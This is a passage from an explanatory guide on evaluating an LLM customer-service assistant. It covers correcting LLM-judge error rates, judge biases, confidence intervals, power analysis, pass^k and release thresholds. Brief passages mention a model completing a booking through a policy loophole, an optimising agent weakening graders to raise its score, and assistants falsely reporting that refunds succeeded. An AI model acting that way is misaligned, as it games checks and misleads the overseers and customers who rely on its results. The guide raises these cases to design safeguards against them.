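F is the fraction of the n judged replies that the judge flagged, r is the corrected failure rate, and g and b are the numbers of good and bad replies in the human-labelled test set. Dividing by the square of Youden's index makes the variance larger for weaker judges.

Suppose the judge has flagged 12.5 percent of 1,000 replies, and the test set has 40 good and 40 bad replies. The corrected rate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of 8.7 percentage points. If the team knew the TPR and TNR exactly, the margin would be only 2.7 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 40 good replies, of which the judge wrongly flagged two. If it had flagged three, the corrected rate would be about 7 percent, and if it had flagged one, about 13 percent. Running the judge on another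 10,000 replies would reduce the margin only to 8.3 points. Lee and colleagues recommend an interval that adjusts for small samples, which here runs from 0 to 17 percent.

More human labels would help, especially for good replies. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between good and bad replies. Here it gives about 62 good replies and 18 bad ones, which reduces the margin to 7.5 points. The even split is still better for developing the judge, since the team needs plenty of failures to see which kinds the judge misses.

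A judge can give a less precise estimate than human labels alone, so it's worth comparing the two. If the manager graded 80 random replies herself and found 10 percent bad, her margin would be 6.6 points, smaller than the judge's. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. For the retailer, a judge with a TPR of 90 percent and a TNR of 99 percent would reduce the margin to about 4 points with 80 random labels. A weaker judge can still be useful, because it picks out replies to read and can grade every new version overnight.

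### Prediction-powered inference

In a newer method, prediction-powered inference, the team runs the judge on a large set of replies, has a person label a small random sample, and subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its average on the large set. Suppose the judge flags 12.5 percent of 1,000 replies as bad. In a separate random sample of 200, it flags 13 percent and the manager finds 10 percent bad. The judge is 3 points too high on the sample, so the estimated share of bad replies is 12.5 − 3 = 9.5 percent.

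*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this estimate varies less than the Rogan–Gladen one. A refined version, PPI++, also adjusts how much weight the judge gets. According to *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for these methods, the best weight guarantees that with enough data the estimate is no worse than one based on the human labels alone, even if the judge's verdicts contain no information.

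Prediction-powered inference can mislead a team that has followed the usual advice on building a judge. The labelled replies must have the same mix of good and bad as the rest, but the retailer's test set is half failures by design. The judge flags 34 of those 80 replies and the manager found 40 failures, so the judge's rate seems to be 7.5 percentage points too low. Adding 7.5 to the judge's 12.5 percent gives 20 percent, twice the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula avoids this problem because it uses the judge's error rates on good and bad replies separately, and Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations that it stays unbiased when the mix changes. The retailer should therefore use prediction-powered inference with a random sample and the Rogan–Gladen formula with a balanced one.

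### When the correction breaks down

The older formula is unreliable when the judge is weak. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula assumes the judge flags bad outputs more often than good ones. If a judge flags 40 percent of bad replies and 30 percent of good ones, the formula divides by the difference, 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of ten points in the result. The formula can also give an impossible result, such as a corrected failure rate of −1.3 percent if the retailer's judge flagged 4 percent of replies. Software can replace this with zero, but the team should suspect that the judge's false-alarm rate has changed or that the 40 good replies gave a poor estimate of it.

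A more dangerous failure produces numbers that are wrong but believable. Suppose the team measures its judge's error rates on replies from the old prompt, then writes a new prompt that makes the assistant more tactful. The assistant's improper promises are now harder to spot, so the judge catches 60 percent of them instead of 80. The true failure rate has risen from 10 to 12 percent, but the flagged rate falls from 12.5 to 11.6 percent. Correcting that flagged rate with the judge's old error rates gives 8.8 percent, so the team would wrongly conclude that the new prompt is better.

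Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology questions, one of his judges had a Youden's index of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Assuming the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. In mathematics, the judges' indices for the two models were closer, and the differences could have been due to chance.

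Fiedler recommends measuring Youden's index separately for each system in a comparison, and reporting both values and their difference. Each new version then needs some fresh human labels, which removes much of the saving that makes judges attractive. For the retailer, collecting a few dozen labels is reasonable before a major change of prompt or model, but probably not after every small edit.

### Biases in LLM judges

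Known biases help explain why a judge's error rates can differ between versions. Li and colleagues summarise earlier findings that LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, answers listed later, fluent prose over accurate facts, and text written by the same model. They also cite a 2025 study in which leading judges gave inconsistent preferences in about a quarter of difficult cases. These findings come from other tasks and models, so the retailer should test its own judge for each bias.

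When a judge compares two replies, such as one from the old prompt and one from the new, their **position** can affect its choice. The team can check for this by running each pair in both orders. If the judge picks the second reply both times in 25 of 100 pairs, those 25 results don't measure quality, and the team can count them as ties. A judge that grades one reply at a time avoids this problem.

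**Length** can affect both kinds of judge. The team can calculate the TPR and TNR separately for short and long replies. If the judge catches 90 percent of improper promises in short replies and 65 percent in long ones, a prompt that makes replies longer will seem to reduce failures.

Husain and Shankar worry less about **own-model preference**. They think using the same model for the assistant and the judge is usually fine, because answering a narrow pass/fail question is a different task from writing the reply, and the check against human labels will show whether the judge is good enough. That is sensible when the retailer tests one assistant. If the retailer compares two models and one of them is also the judge, it should measure the judge's error rates on each model's replies.

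Judges can also be too generous. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 answers three times on a scale of 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97 percent of the answers and Qwen for 92 percent. But their scores averaged 23 and 10 points higher than those of nine human raters, and correlated with them at only 0.28 and 0.34. Both judges are old and the answers came from GPT-2, so a current model should do much better. The experiment still shows why repeating a verdict is no evidence that it is right.

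A judge whose average scores match people's may still struggle with different cases. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared eight human raters with 17 small open models on 1,600 news summaries. They called a case hard if its ratings still varied unusually after they adjusted for the summary's quality and each rater's strictness. Checking a summary's facts against the article was hard for the models in 75 percent of cases and for people in 51 percent. Judging coherence was hard for the models in 35 percent and for people in 57 percent. Comparing a reply with a refund policy resembles the factual check, so cases the retailer's manager finds easy may be hard for the judge.

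### Keeping a judge accurate in use

The strongest reason to keep checking comes from Meta, which had used one panel of judges for more than a year while the usual measurements of the individual judges looked acceptable. When auditors first compared the panel's overall verdicts with independently reviewed labels, its Youden's index for failures the agent could have avoided was −0.022, no better than chance. According to Luo and Gao, the people working alongside the judges had been making up for the panel's weakness. The index rose to 0.22, 0.33 and then 0.55 in later audits.

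At Meta, a human reviewer and an automated judge label each sampled conversation independently. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and makes the final decision. For one agent, this process classified task completion correctly in 82 percent of conversations, compared with 76 percent for the judge alone and 68 percent for people alone. For another agent, the figures were 82, 75 and 75 percent. Luo and Gao give no margins of error, and they had to correct some of the expert labels used as the standard. Meta was also revising its guidelines and retraining its reviewers during the same period, so the judges' improvement can't be credited to any single change.

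A judge that works well at Meta may still work badly for the retailer. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) criticise the common assumption that a judge validated in an earlier study is valid for a new task. Their framework has 45 questions for people who build judges, including what the criteria miss, whether the trial data contained difficult cases and what harm a wrong verdict could cause. They also ask for the judge model's version and access date. If the provider updates the model, the retailer can cheaply rerun its 80 test replies. It needs new labels when the policy, the customers or the assistant's style changes, because the old replies no longer represent what the judge has to grade.

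### When the grader was wrong

Code graders need checking too. The CORE-Bench grader that rejected "96.12" for having too few decimal places should have accepted any answer within a small tolerance. Someone has to choose that tolerance for each task, because a difference of 0.01 that is harmless in a reproduced research result would be an error in a $64 refund.

The flight booking that Claude Opus 4.5 completed through a loophole is a harder case, because the grader worked as intended. No test of the grader's accuracy would have revealed the problem, since the expected answer was in doubt. If the airline accepts the loophole, the team has to change the criterion and regrade earlier runs. If it doesn't, the team should add a rule against it to the policy that the agent reads.

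Both of these errors lowered a score, which gives a team a reason to investigate. A grader that wrongly passes bad work raises the score, and few teams investigate a high score. Anthropic's rule is not to take any score at face value until someone has looked into the details of the eval and read some of the transcripts. At the retailer, those transcripts should include conversations that passed.

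## How many cases are enough to trust a score?

A score can mislead even when every grader is right, because the team has tested only a sample of what customers might ask. Suppose the refund assistant passes 80 of 100 unrelated tasks, with one trial each. On another 100 tasks of the same kind it might have passed 76 or 85. The standard error measures how far such scores typically fall from the true rate, meaning the rate the team would find if it could test every request of that kind. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks:

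standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95 percent confidence interval, here about 72 to 88 percent. If the team repeated the eval many times with fresh tasks, about 95 percent of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Reducing it from 8 points to 4 takes 400 tasks, and reducing it to 2 points takes 1,600.

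### Intervals for small sets

Miller's interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objects that specialised evals often have only tens or hundreds of cases, too few for this approximation to be safe. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of the time.

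The errors are most obvious near 100 percent. If the assistant passes all of 20 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if 20 successes proved that it never fails. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, which dates from 1927:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Result | Bell-curve interval | Wilson interval |
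|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 77 to 103 percent | 70 to 97 percent |
| 20 of 20 | 100 to 100 percent | 84 to 100 percent |
| 34 of 40 | 74 to 96 percent | 71 to 93 percent |
| 80 of 100 | 72 to 88 percent | 71 to 87 percent |

The two methods give nearly the same interval at 100 tasks with a middling score, and the difference shrinks as the set grows. The Python library SciPy calculates the Wilson interval in one line, so a team has little reason to use the other method for a simple pass rate. The third row is the retailer's result on claims above $100. Reporting that group separately was good advice, but 40 tasks are too few to tell whether the assistant mishandles 7 percent of large claims or 29 percent.

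### Comparing two versions

A team usually wants to know whether a new version is worse than the old one. Suppose a new prompt lowers the true pass rate from 80 to 77 percent. With 100,000 conversations a year, 3,000 more customers would get a bad result. Anthropic once missed a drop of about this size before a release.

A power calculation gives the number of tasks the team needs to detect such a fall. The team first chooses two error rates. By convention it accepts a false alarm 5 percent of the time when nothing has changed, and wants an 80 percent chance (the "power") of detecting a real fall of this size. On the bell curve these choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84. If each version gets its own separate set of tasks, the number per version is:

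n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² = 7.84 × 0.3371 / 0.0009 ≈ 2,900

That is 5,800 tasks in all, which few product teams will ever write. Much of the noise comes from luck in the draw, since one version may happen to get easier tasks. Running both versions on the same tasks removes this luck. The team then scores each task −1 if the new version lost it, +1 if the new version gained it and 0 if the verdict stayed the same. Suppose it loses 6 percent of tasks and gains 3 percent. The average is −0.03 and the variance is 0.06 + 0.03 − 0.03² = 0.0891, so:

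n = 7.84 × 0.0891 / 0.0009 ≈ 780

Both versions run on the same 780 tasks. Pairing the results this way usually reduces the number of tasks needed, because different versions tend to fail the same tasks. Miller calls this gain "free". It is larger when the versions disagree on fewer tasks. If their results on each task were unrelated, 18.4 percent of tasks would change from pass to fail and 15.4 percent from fail to pass, and the formula would again give about 2,900 tasks.

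Some disagreements come only from sampling. The team can estimate how many by running the unchanged assistant twice on the same tasks and counting the verdicts that flip. If 5 percent flip in each direction, a plan that assumes 6 percent lost and 3 percent gained is too optimistic.

The retailer's 100 tasks are far too few to detect the fall reliably. The expected result is six tasks lost and three gained, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 3. A test of this size would detect the fall about one time in six. The other five times, the developer would see "no significant difference" and might well conclude that the prompt was harmless.

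### Why 20 to 50 tasks can be enough at first

The same formula puts numbers on Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks, which relies on early changes having large effects.

| Real change in the pass rate | Share of tasks that change, in the main direction and against it | Tasks needed, both versions on the same set |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 33 percent, 3 percent | 24 |
| 20 points | 25 percent, 5 percent | 51 |
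| 10 points | 15 percent, 5 percent | 149 |
| 3 points | 6 percent, 3 percent | about 780 |
| 1 point | 3 percent, 2 percent | about 3,900 |

The shares in the middle column are assumptions, and the formula is rough for the smallest sets, but the pattern that smaller changes take more tasks to detect is reliable. When the retailer deletes the seven-day policy page, eight of its first 24 tasks might go from fail to pass and one from pass to fail, which is hard to attribute to chance. A year later, when the assistant passes nearly everything and the changes are small, the same 24 tasks will show almost nothing.

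Small losses can also add up unnoticed. Ten edits that each lower the rate by one point would lower it by ten points in total. A set of 150 tasks is probably too small to detect any one of these losses but large enough to detect the total, so the team should occasionally compare the current version with one from several months ago as well as with the previous one.

Official guidance now includes this kind of planning. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to use power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of test items, and to report results with standard errors or intervals. The advice is for outside evaluators running existing tests on models, but the arithmetic is the same for a product. In the United States, the National Institute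 of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, and its intended readers include companies that deploy AI.

### Errors that must almost never happen

For some errors, such as a refund paid to the wrong person, the acceptable rate is close to zero. Suppose the team runs 300 representative conversations and finds no wrong payment. The team can then say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 percent. If the rate were 1 percent, a run of 300 with no errors would happen only 4.9 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). A rate of 0.5 percent would produce the same result 22 percent of the time, so the test cannot rule it out.

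The rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent cases with no failures. The Bayesian formula that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives almost the same limit. For 300 clean conversations, the limit is about 1 percent, which would still be 1,000 wrong payments at 100,000 conversations a year. To support a limit of one in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 clean conversations. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent, and an LLM judge that misses some failures would raise it further.

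The rule applies only to conversations like those in the sample, so a clean result on invented edge cases doesn't directly show how often the system will fail for customers.

If the team knows when an error is likely, a deliberately unrepresentative test can set a much lower upper limit on how often it happens. Suppose the payment service fails in 1 percent of real conversations. A random sample of 300 would contain about three failures, too few to test how the assistant reports them. The team could instead make a test payment service fail in 300 varied conversations. If the assistant never claims that the refund went through, its rate of false claims in that situation is below about 1 percent, and false claims from this cause should reach fewer than one customer in 10,000 (1 percent of 1 percent). This holds only if the staged failures resemble real ones, and it leaves out causes nobody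 has thought of. For preventing wrong payments, a check in code that blocks them is better than either test.

### When 100 tasks count as fewer

All these formulas assume that tasks are independent. Suppose the retailer's 100 tasks are 20 situations, each in five wordings. If the assistant treats all five wordings alike, the team has only 20 separate observations, and the standard error is 8.9 points instead of 4.

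Usually the wordings agree often but not always. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly results within a group go together. It is 0 when one wording's result is no help in predicting another's and 1 when they always match. For groups of m tasks:

effective number of tasks = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With five wordings and ρ = 0.5, the 100 tasks are worth 33, and the standard error is 6.9 points.

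Related questions can also make published scores look more precise than they are. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test that has several questions about each passage. The ordinary formula gave 0.44 points, and a version that allows for the grouping gave 1.34, so DROP's 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones. Allowing for grouping nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, but raised it by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test. The increase is hard to guess in advance, so the team should record which tasks belong together and calculate it. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the corrected formula gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups, and recommend a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

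Trials can also be related through the environment they run in. If the test payment service goes down for ten minutes while 40 trials are running, the team may record 40 failures with one cause. The International Network warns that providers sometimes serve a model in a degraded state that is hard to detect from overall scores. An eval that finishes in twenty minutes samples only the model's state at that time. Resetting the database for every trial prevents some of these links, and spreading the trials over several days weakens others. When comparing two versions, the team should alternate between them so that an outage affects both. If it runs the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, it can't tell whether a difference in scores came from the new prompt or from different conditions on the two days.

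### More trials or more tasks?

Repeated trials of one task are a group of related results, so the same formula applies. Suppose the team runs each of its 100 tasks ten times and the assistant passes 800 of the 1,000 trials. If the trials were independent, the standard error would be 1.3 points. If ρ is one third, they count as only 250 independent tasks and the standard error is 2.5 points. Unlimited trials would show exactly how the assistant does on these 100 tasks, but they would still count as no more than 300 independent tasks because they don't show how it does in situations the team left out.

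*Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), by engineers at the job site Indeed, suggests starting with three or five trials per task. More tasks keep reducing the error, whereas extra trials soon stop helping. Miller works through a case in which difficulty is spread evenly, from tasks that almost always pass to tasks that almost never do. Going from one trial per task to four halves the score's variance, but no number of trials can remove more than two thirds of it. Extra trials can still help a team that can't write more tasks. In an example with 198 questions, going from one trial per question to ten shrinks the smallest difference the team can reliably detect from about 13 points to 7.5.

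The value of repeating questions or adding new ones depends on where the variation in scores comes from. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, compares two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83 percent. One set has word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. Models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their scores varied more from one table question to the next. New questions are therefore more useful than repeats for the table set, while repeats help more with the logic questions.

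NIST also distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on exactly the questions in the set, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The retailer uses its regression suite to check whether the assistant still handles those particular tasks, and enough trials can answer that almost exactly. When the retailer also uses the score to predict how customers will fare, the choice of tasks adds uncertainty that more trials can't remove. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Likewise, a developer could prove that a new prompt is better on the retailer's 100 tasks and still not know whether it is better for customers.

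To calculate the error correctly, the team averages the trials for each task and then calculates the standard error from those 100 averages. Another method is the bootstrap, in which a program draws 100 tasks at random from the set, allowing repeats and keeping each task's trials together, and recalculates the score. After several thousand draws, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the recalculated scores. When Indeed tested this method on simulated data with 200 inputs and five runs each, 95.2 percent of the intervals contained the true accuracy.

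Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow on small sets, which seems to contradict Indeed's result, but the two simulations tested different conditions. Indeed fixed the true accuracy at 70 percent and used at least 100 inputs. Bowyer and colleagues used as few as three questions and included accuracies close to 0 and 100 percent, where small samples are least reliable. The bootstrap is reasonable for a few hundred tasks with a score well away from 0 and 100 percent, but it is a poor choice for 30 tasks that nearly all pass. If all of them pass, it gives an interval of zero width, as the bell-curve formula does.

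Two ways of getting a steadier score also change what it measures. The first is to take the majority verdict of three trials. If each trial succeeds 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 78 percent of the time, but a customer gets only one reply, so the score overstates how often the assistant succeeds. The second is to lower the temperature so that trials vary less, which Miller advises against unless the product will run at the lower setting. At temperature zero, a request that the assistant now handles correctly 70 percent of the time might always succeed, and one that it handles correctly 40 percent of the time might always fail, so the score would no longer describe the assistant that customers use.

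### One success or every success

With several trials per task, the team has to choose what to count. The average pass rate is the obvious choice. Two other measures have nearly identical names:

- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

Suppose the assistant succeeds on 75 percent of its attempts at a task. Over three attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³ = 98 percent and pass^3 is 0.75³ = 42 percent. The gap grows with more attempts. With ten, pass@10 is almost 100 percent and pass^10 is below 6 percent.

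Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that have to be consistent. A programmer who asks a model for five versions of a function and keeps whichever passes the tests benefits from pass@5. The retailer's customers can't choose among attempts in this way. If the assistant refuses a customer's valid claim, the customer probably won't ask again, and if it pays the wrong person in one of three attempts, the two correct attempts don't undo the mistake. The refund assistant should therefore be judged on pass^k, with the average pass rate beside it to show what share of customers get a good result.

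Comparing the average with pass^3 also helps the team diagnose failures. An assistant that passes each task 75 percent of the time has an average of 75 percent and a pass^3 of 42 percent. One that always passes three quarters of its tasks and always fails the rest has the same average but a pass^3 of 75 percent. The team can look for a specific fault in the tasks the second assistant fails, such as a missing policy page. The first assistant is unreliable on every task, so it may need a clearer prompt, a better model or a check in code.

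With three trials per task, the team can estimate pass^3 as the share of tasks that pass all three, but more trials give a steadier estimate. If a task passes eight of ten trials, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three trials contain only passes, so the estimate for that task is about 47 percent. The team calculates this for each task and then averages the results. Cubing the overall pass rate instead would hide the difference between the two assistants above.

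### Reliability on easy questions

Even the best current models score much lower when the measure requires consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four, each made up of close variants of one original.

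The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right across repeated attempts and the whole family, the same five averaged 86 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. All five scored 100 percent on the lenient measure, which required only one success in four, so they failed because they were inconsistent, not because they were unable to answer some kind of question. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict measures ranged from 8 to 80 points.

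These figures probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts. Visual perception also accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and a refund assistant that handles only text would avoid those. The strict score is also less precise because it counts 136 families instead of 544 separate questions. A model that scores 86 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, so a difference of 2 or 3 points between two models may be chance.

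The retailer can easily copy the design. It could write the cracked-kettle request in four ways, run each several times, and count the family as a pass only if every trial ends with one refund of $64 and an honest reply. With four trials per wording, an assistant that passes 97 percent of single trials would pass all 16 only 61 percent of the time if its errors were independent (0.97 to the power of 16), even though it would seem almost ready by the usual single-trial measure.

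## How do eval results change a system and decide its release?

A team that knows how far to trust its scores can use them to improve the system. It runs the evaluation set, reads the failed traces, changes one thing and runs the set again. The change might be a line in the prompt, the number of passages the search returns, a tool's description or the model. Changing one thing at a time is slower, but it lets the team tell which changes helped.

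Rerunning the evals after a revision matters because many sensible revisions make the system worse. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a card-support agent at the digital bank Nubank, tested on simulated customers. The original agent handed customers to a person unnecessarily in 22.4 percent of conversations. Three revisions raised that rate to between 28.8 and 34.0 percent before a fourth lowered it to 16.0 percent.

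### Searching too often or too seldom

Anthropic faced a harder version of the problem when it built evals for web search in its chatbot, Claude.ai. The model had to search for the weather, answer from memory when someone asked who founded Apple, and still do long research when a question called for it. The team wrote tasks that tested whether the model searched when it should and didn't when it shouldn't. They revised the prompts and the eval many times before the balance was right, and they still add tasks as new problems turn up.

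Anthropic gives no scores, but a made-up example shows why this takes so many rounds. Suppose a team has 100 questions that need a search and 100 that don't.

| Instruction in the prompt | Missed searches | Needless searches | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 5 | 82.5 percent |
| Search whenever a fact may have changed | 6 | 38 | 78 percent |
| The same, but answer settled facts from memory | 14 | 12 | 87 percent |

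A team that tests only questions that need a search would choose the plain instruction to search, which gets 94 percent of them right. If the team also tests questions that don't need a search, the longer instruction looks best. But a needless search makes the user wait a few seconds, while a missed one may produce a wrong answer. If users ask both kinds of question equally often and a missed search does more than 3.25 times as much harm as a needless one, the plain instruction is the best of the three, even though it has the lowest overall score.

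The eval also needs to change, because some questions are hard to classify. "Who runs Apple?" looks like the question about its founders, but its answer can change, so somebody has to decide whether the model should check it.

### Overfitting the evaluation set

When a team keeps a change because the score went up, part of the gain may be luck. Suppose the retailer tries 20 wordings of its prompt, none of which makes any difference to customers, and each wording's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The best of the 20 will, on average, score about 5.6 points above the mean, because the largest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the middle.

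Fixes can also be too specific. A developer who adds the rule "a cracked kettle counts as damaged goods" fixes one task but doesn't help a customer with a chipped mug. Machine-learning researchers call both problems overfitting, which means that a system performs better on the cases used to build it than on new ones.

The team can detect this with a held-out set of tasks that it doesn't use for tuning, like the test set for an LLM judge. If the score rises from 80 to 92 percent on the tuning set but only from 80 to 83 percent on the held-out set, customers will probably never see about three quarters of the apparent gain. With 100 held-out tasks, this estimate is rough.

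The developers of GitHub Copilot's inline code suggestions relied heavily on just 19 must-have cases when choosing among the many versions of each model they saved during training (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026, *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*). Scores ranged from 14 to 19, and both models they shipped had the top score in their training runs. Across nine later A/B tests, this score had almost no relationship with how much suggested code users kept (rank correlations of 0.13 and 0.06, depending on when the team measured it). Gong and colleagues still find the set useful for screening out known faults.

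Developers can overfit to experiments on users too. Gong and colleagues tested 24 candidates on users, chose which models to ship based on those experiments, and reported the shipped models' results from the same experiments. They acknowledge that this can exaggerate the gains.

### Letting an agent run the loop

In 2026 a coding agent can do most of this work. It can write tasks and graders, propose a new prompt, run the evals and repeat the process. GEPA, a widely used method, has a strong model criticise the errors, rewrite the prompt and keep the versions that score best. According to Husain and Shankar, this kind of tuning can take hundreds or thousands of evaluations, so minor overfitting can become a large problem within an afternoon.

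Nubank used GEPA to improve the prompts of its LLM judges. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, held out 30 percent of the labelled examples from tuning. On one criterion, whether the agent verified the customer's input, a hand-written prompt was right 69 percent of the time, which was worse than always giving the more common verdict (78 percent). The tuned prompt reached 89 percent. But that criterion had only 90 labelled examples, 27 of them held out, so the tuned judge got only three more right than the constant verdict did. The evidence is much stronger for a criterion with 816 examples, where tuning raised accuracy from 58 to 73 percent.

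Husain and Shankar recommend writing prompts by hand at first, because an optimiser can only improve an already defined score and can't discover new kinds of failure. If the team uses an agent to improve the system and gives it access to the whole project, they should store the held-out tasks where the agent can't read them. The agent also shouldn't be able to change the graders without review, since weakening a grader is often the easiest way to raise a score.

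*A/B Agent* (2026) describes an agent that proposes strategies for A/B tests. Judges help the agent refine its proposals, but a different model produces the reported scores. The agent can see only experiments that finished before the one it is planning for.

### Capability and regression suites

A single pass rate is a poor guide to release if it mixes tasks the system has always handled with tasks it can't yet do reliably. Anthropic keeps the two kinds of task in separate suites. The capability suite holds tasks the system often fails, so its score starts low and gives the team something to improve. Once the system passes a task reliably, the team moves it to the regression suite, where the score should stay near 100 percent.

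The retailer's capability suite might contain messages that each cover three orders. A 30 percent score on these messages is not a reason to hold back a release, as long as the assistant sends such customers to staff. Capability suites also support eval-driven development. Anthropic often builds features that work only moderately well, betting that models will be good enough in a few months.

A failure in the regression suite needs checking before it blocks a release, because the system occasionally fails even tasks it handles reliably. The team could run the failed task ten more times and block the release if two or more of those trials fail. This rule would block the release 1.6 percent of the time if the system still passes the task 98 percent of the time, and 85 percent of the time if the pass rate has dropped to 70 percent. An automatic retry, by contrast, would disregard the failure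 after a single success.

### Which failures should block a release?

Husain and Shankar suggest reporting one pass rate for checks that should block a release and another for problems the company can tolerate. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* similarly recommends whichever of two experimental versions improves developers' experience while staying within a limit on recall, the share of relevant cases that the system finds.

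The retailer can set its limits from the cost of each error. Suppose a conversation costs $5 with staff and 50 cents with the assistant, a saving of $4.50. An error that costs $45 would cancel the saving if it happened in 10 percent of conversations ($4.50 / $45). The costs below are invented and include lost customers and staff time.

| Error | Cost of one | Rate that cancels the saving | Limit | Cost per conversation at the limit |
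|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt reply | $0.50 | None | 10 percent, warn only | $0.05 |
| Refusing a valid claim | $45 | 10 percent | 2 percent | $0.90 |
| Reporting a refund that failed | $90 | 5 percent | 1 percent | $0.90 |
| Paying the wrong person | $900 | 0.5 percent | 0.05 percent | $0.45 |

The limits have to be well below the break-even rates because the costs of the different errors add up. An assistant at all four limits would make errors costing $2.30 per conversation and still save $2.20. A company may also refuse to accept any rate of payments to strangers, however profitable the assistant is.

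These limits apply to true rates, which the team can only estimate. By the rule of three, 300 representative conversations without a false report are just enough to give 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 percent. But requiring this result would reject an assistant with a true rate of 0.5 percent nearly four times in five. With 2,000 conversations, the team could accept up to 12 false reports with the same confidence, and that assistant would pass about 79 percent of the time. Supporting the limit on payments to the wrong person would take 6,000 conversations without such a payment, so the identity check belongs in code.

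### New models and silent changes

Switching models is the largest single change most teams make. Anthropic writes that teams with evals can upgrade in days while others face weeks of testing. On its event page for *Evals for AI Agents* (2026), it also says that most teams shipping agents can't tell whether a new model improves their product, but it offers no data.

A new model may need a new prompt before it can be compared fairly with the old one. When Nubank moved its card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new model stopped looking up customers' details before it replied. GPT-4.1 had done this without an explicit instruction, but GPT-5 followed instructions more literally. Gupta and colleagues added one instruction to call the tools first. GPT-5 then had lower failure rates than GPT-4.1 on every criterion except conciseness, and it did better with customers. Testing both models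 only on the old prompt might have led the team to reject GPT-5.

Evals also make it practical to consider many models. Alcobaça and colleagues tested 29 configurations of freely available models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The one they chose, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, had information-retrieval failures in 35.2 percent of conversations, compared with 2.4 percent for the model it would replace. They therefore worked on its prompt before any customer used it. In a live A/B test, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change significantly.

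Evals also need to be rerun because providers can update a model without announcing it. Galtea's *Offline vs. Online LLM evaluation* claims that versions of GPT-4 changed their behaviour repeatedly during 2024 while keeping the same names. Galtea gives no measurements, so this is weak evidence of how often it happens, but checking for it takes little effort. A team that runs a small fixed set of test cases against the live model every night would notice a large shift the next morning. Galtea's argument that offline evals can't detect such a shift applies to teams that run them only when their own code changes.

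The nightly run should also regrade some stored replies, since a silent update can change the judge too. If the verdicts on those old replies change, the judge has changed. If they stay the same while the score on new replies falls, the likely cause is the assistant or something it depends on.

### From release to use

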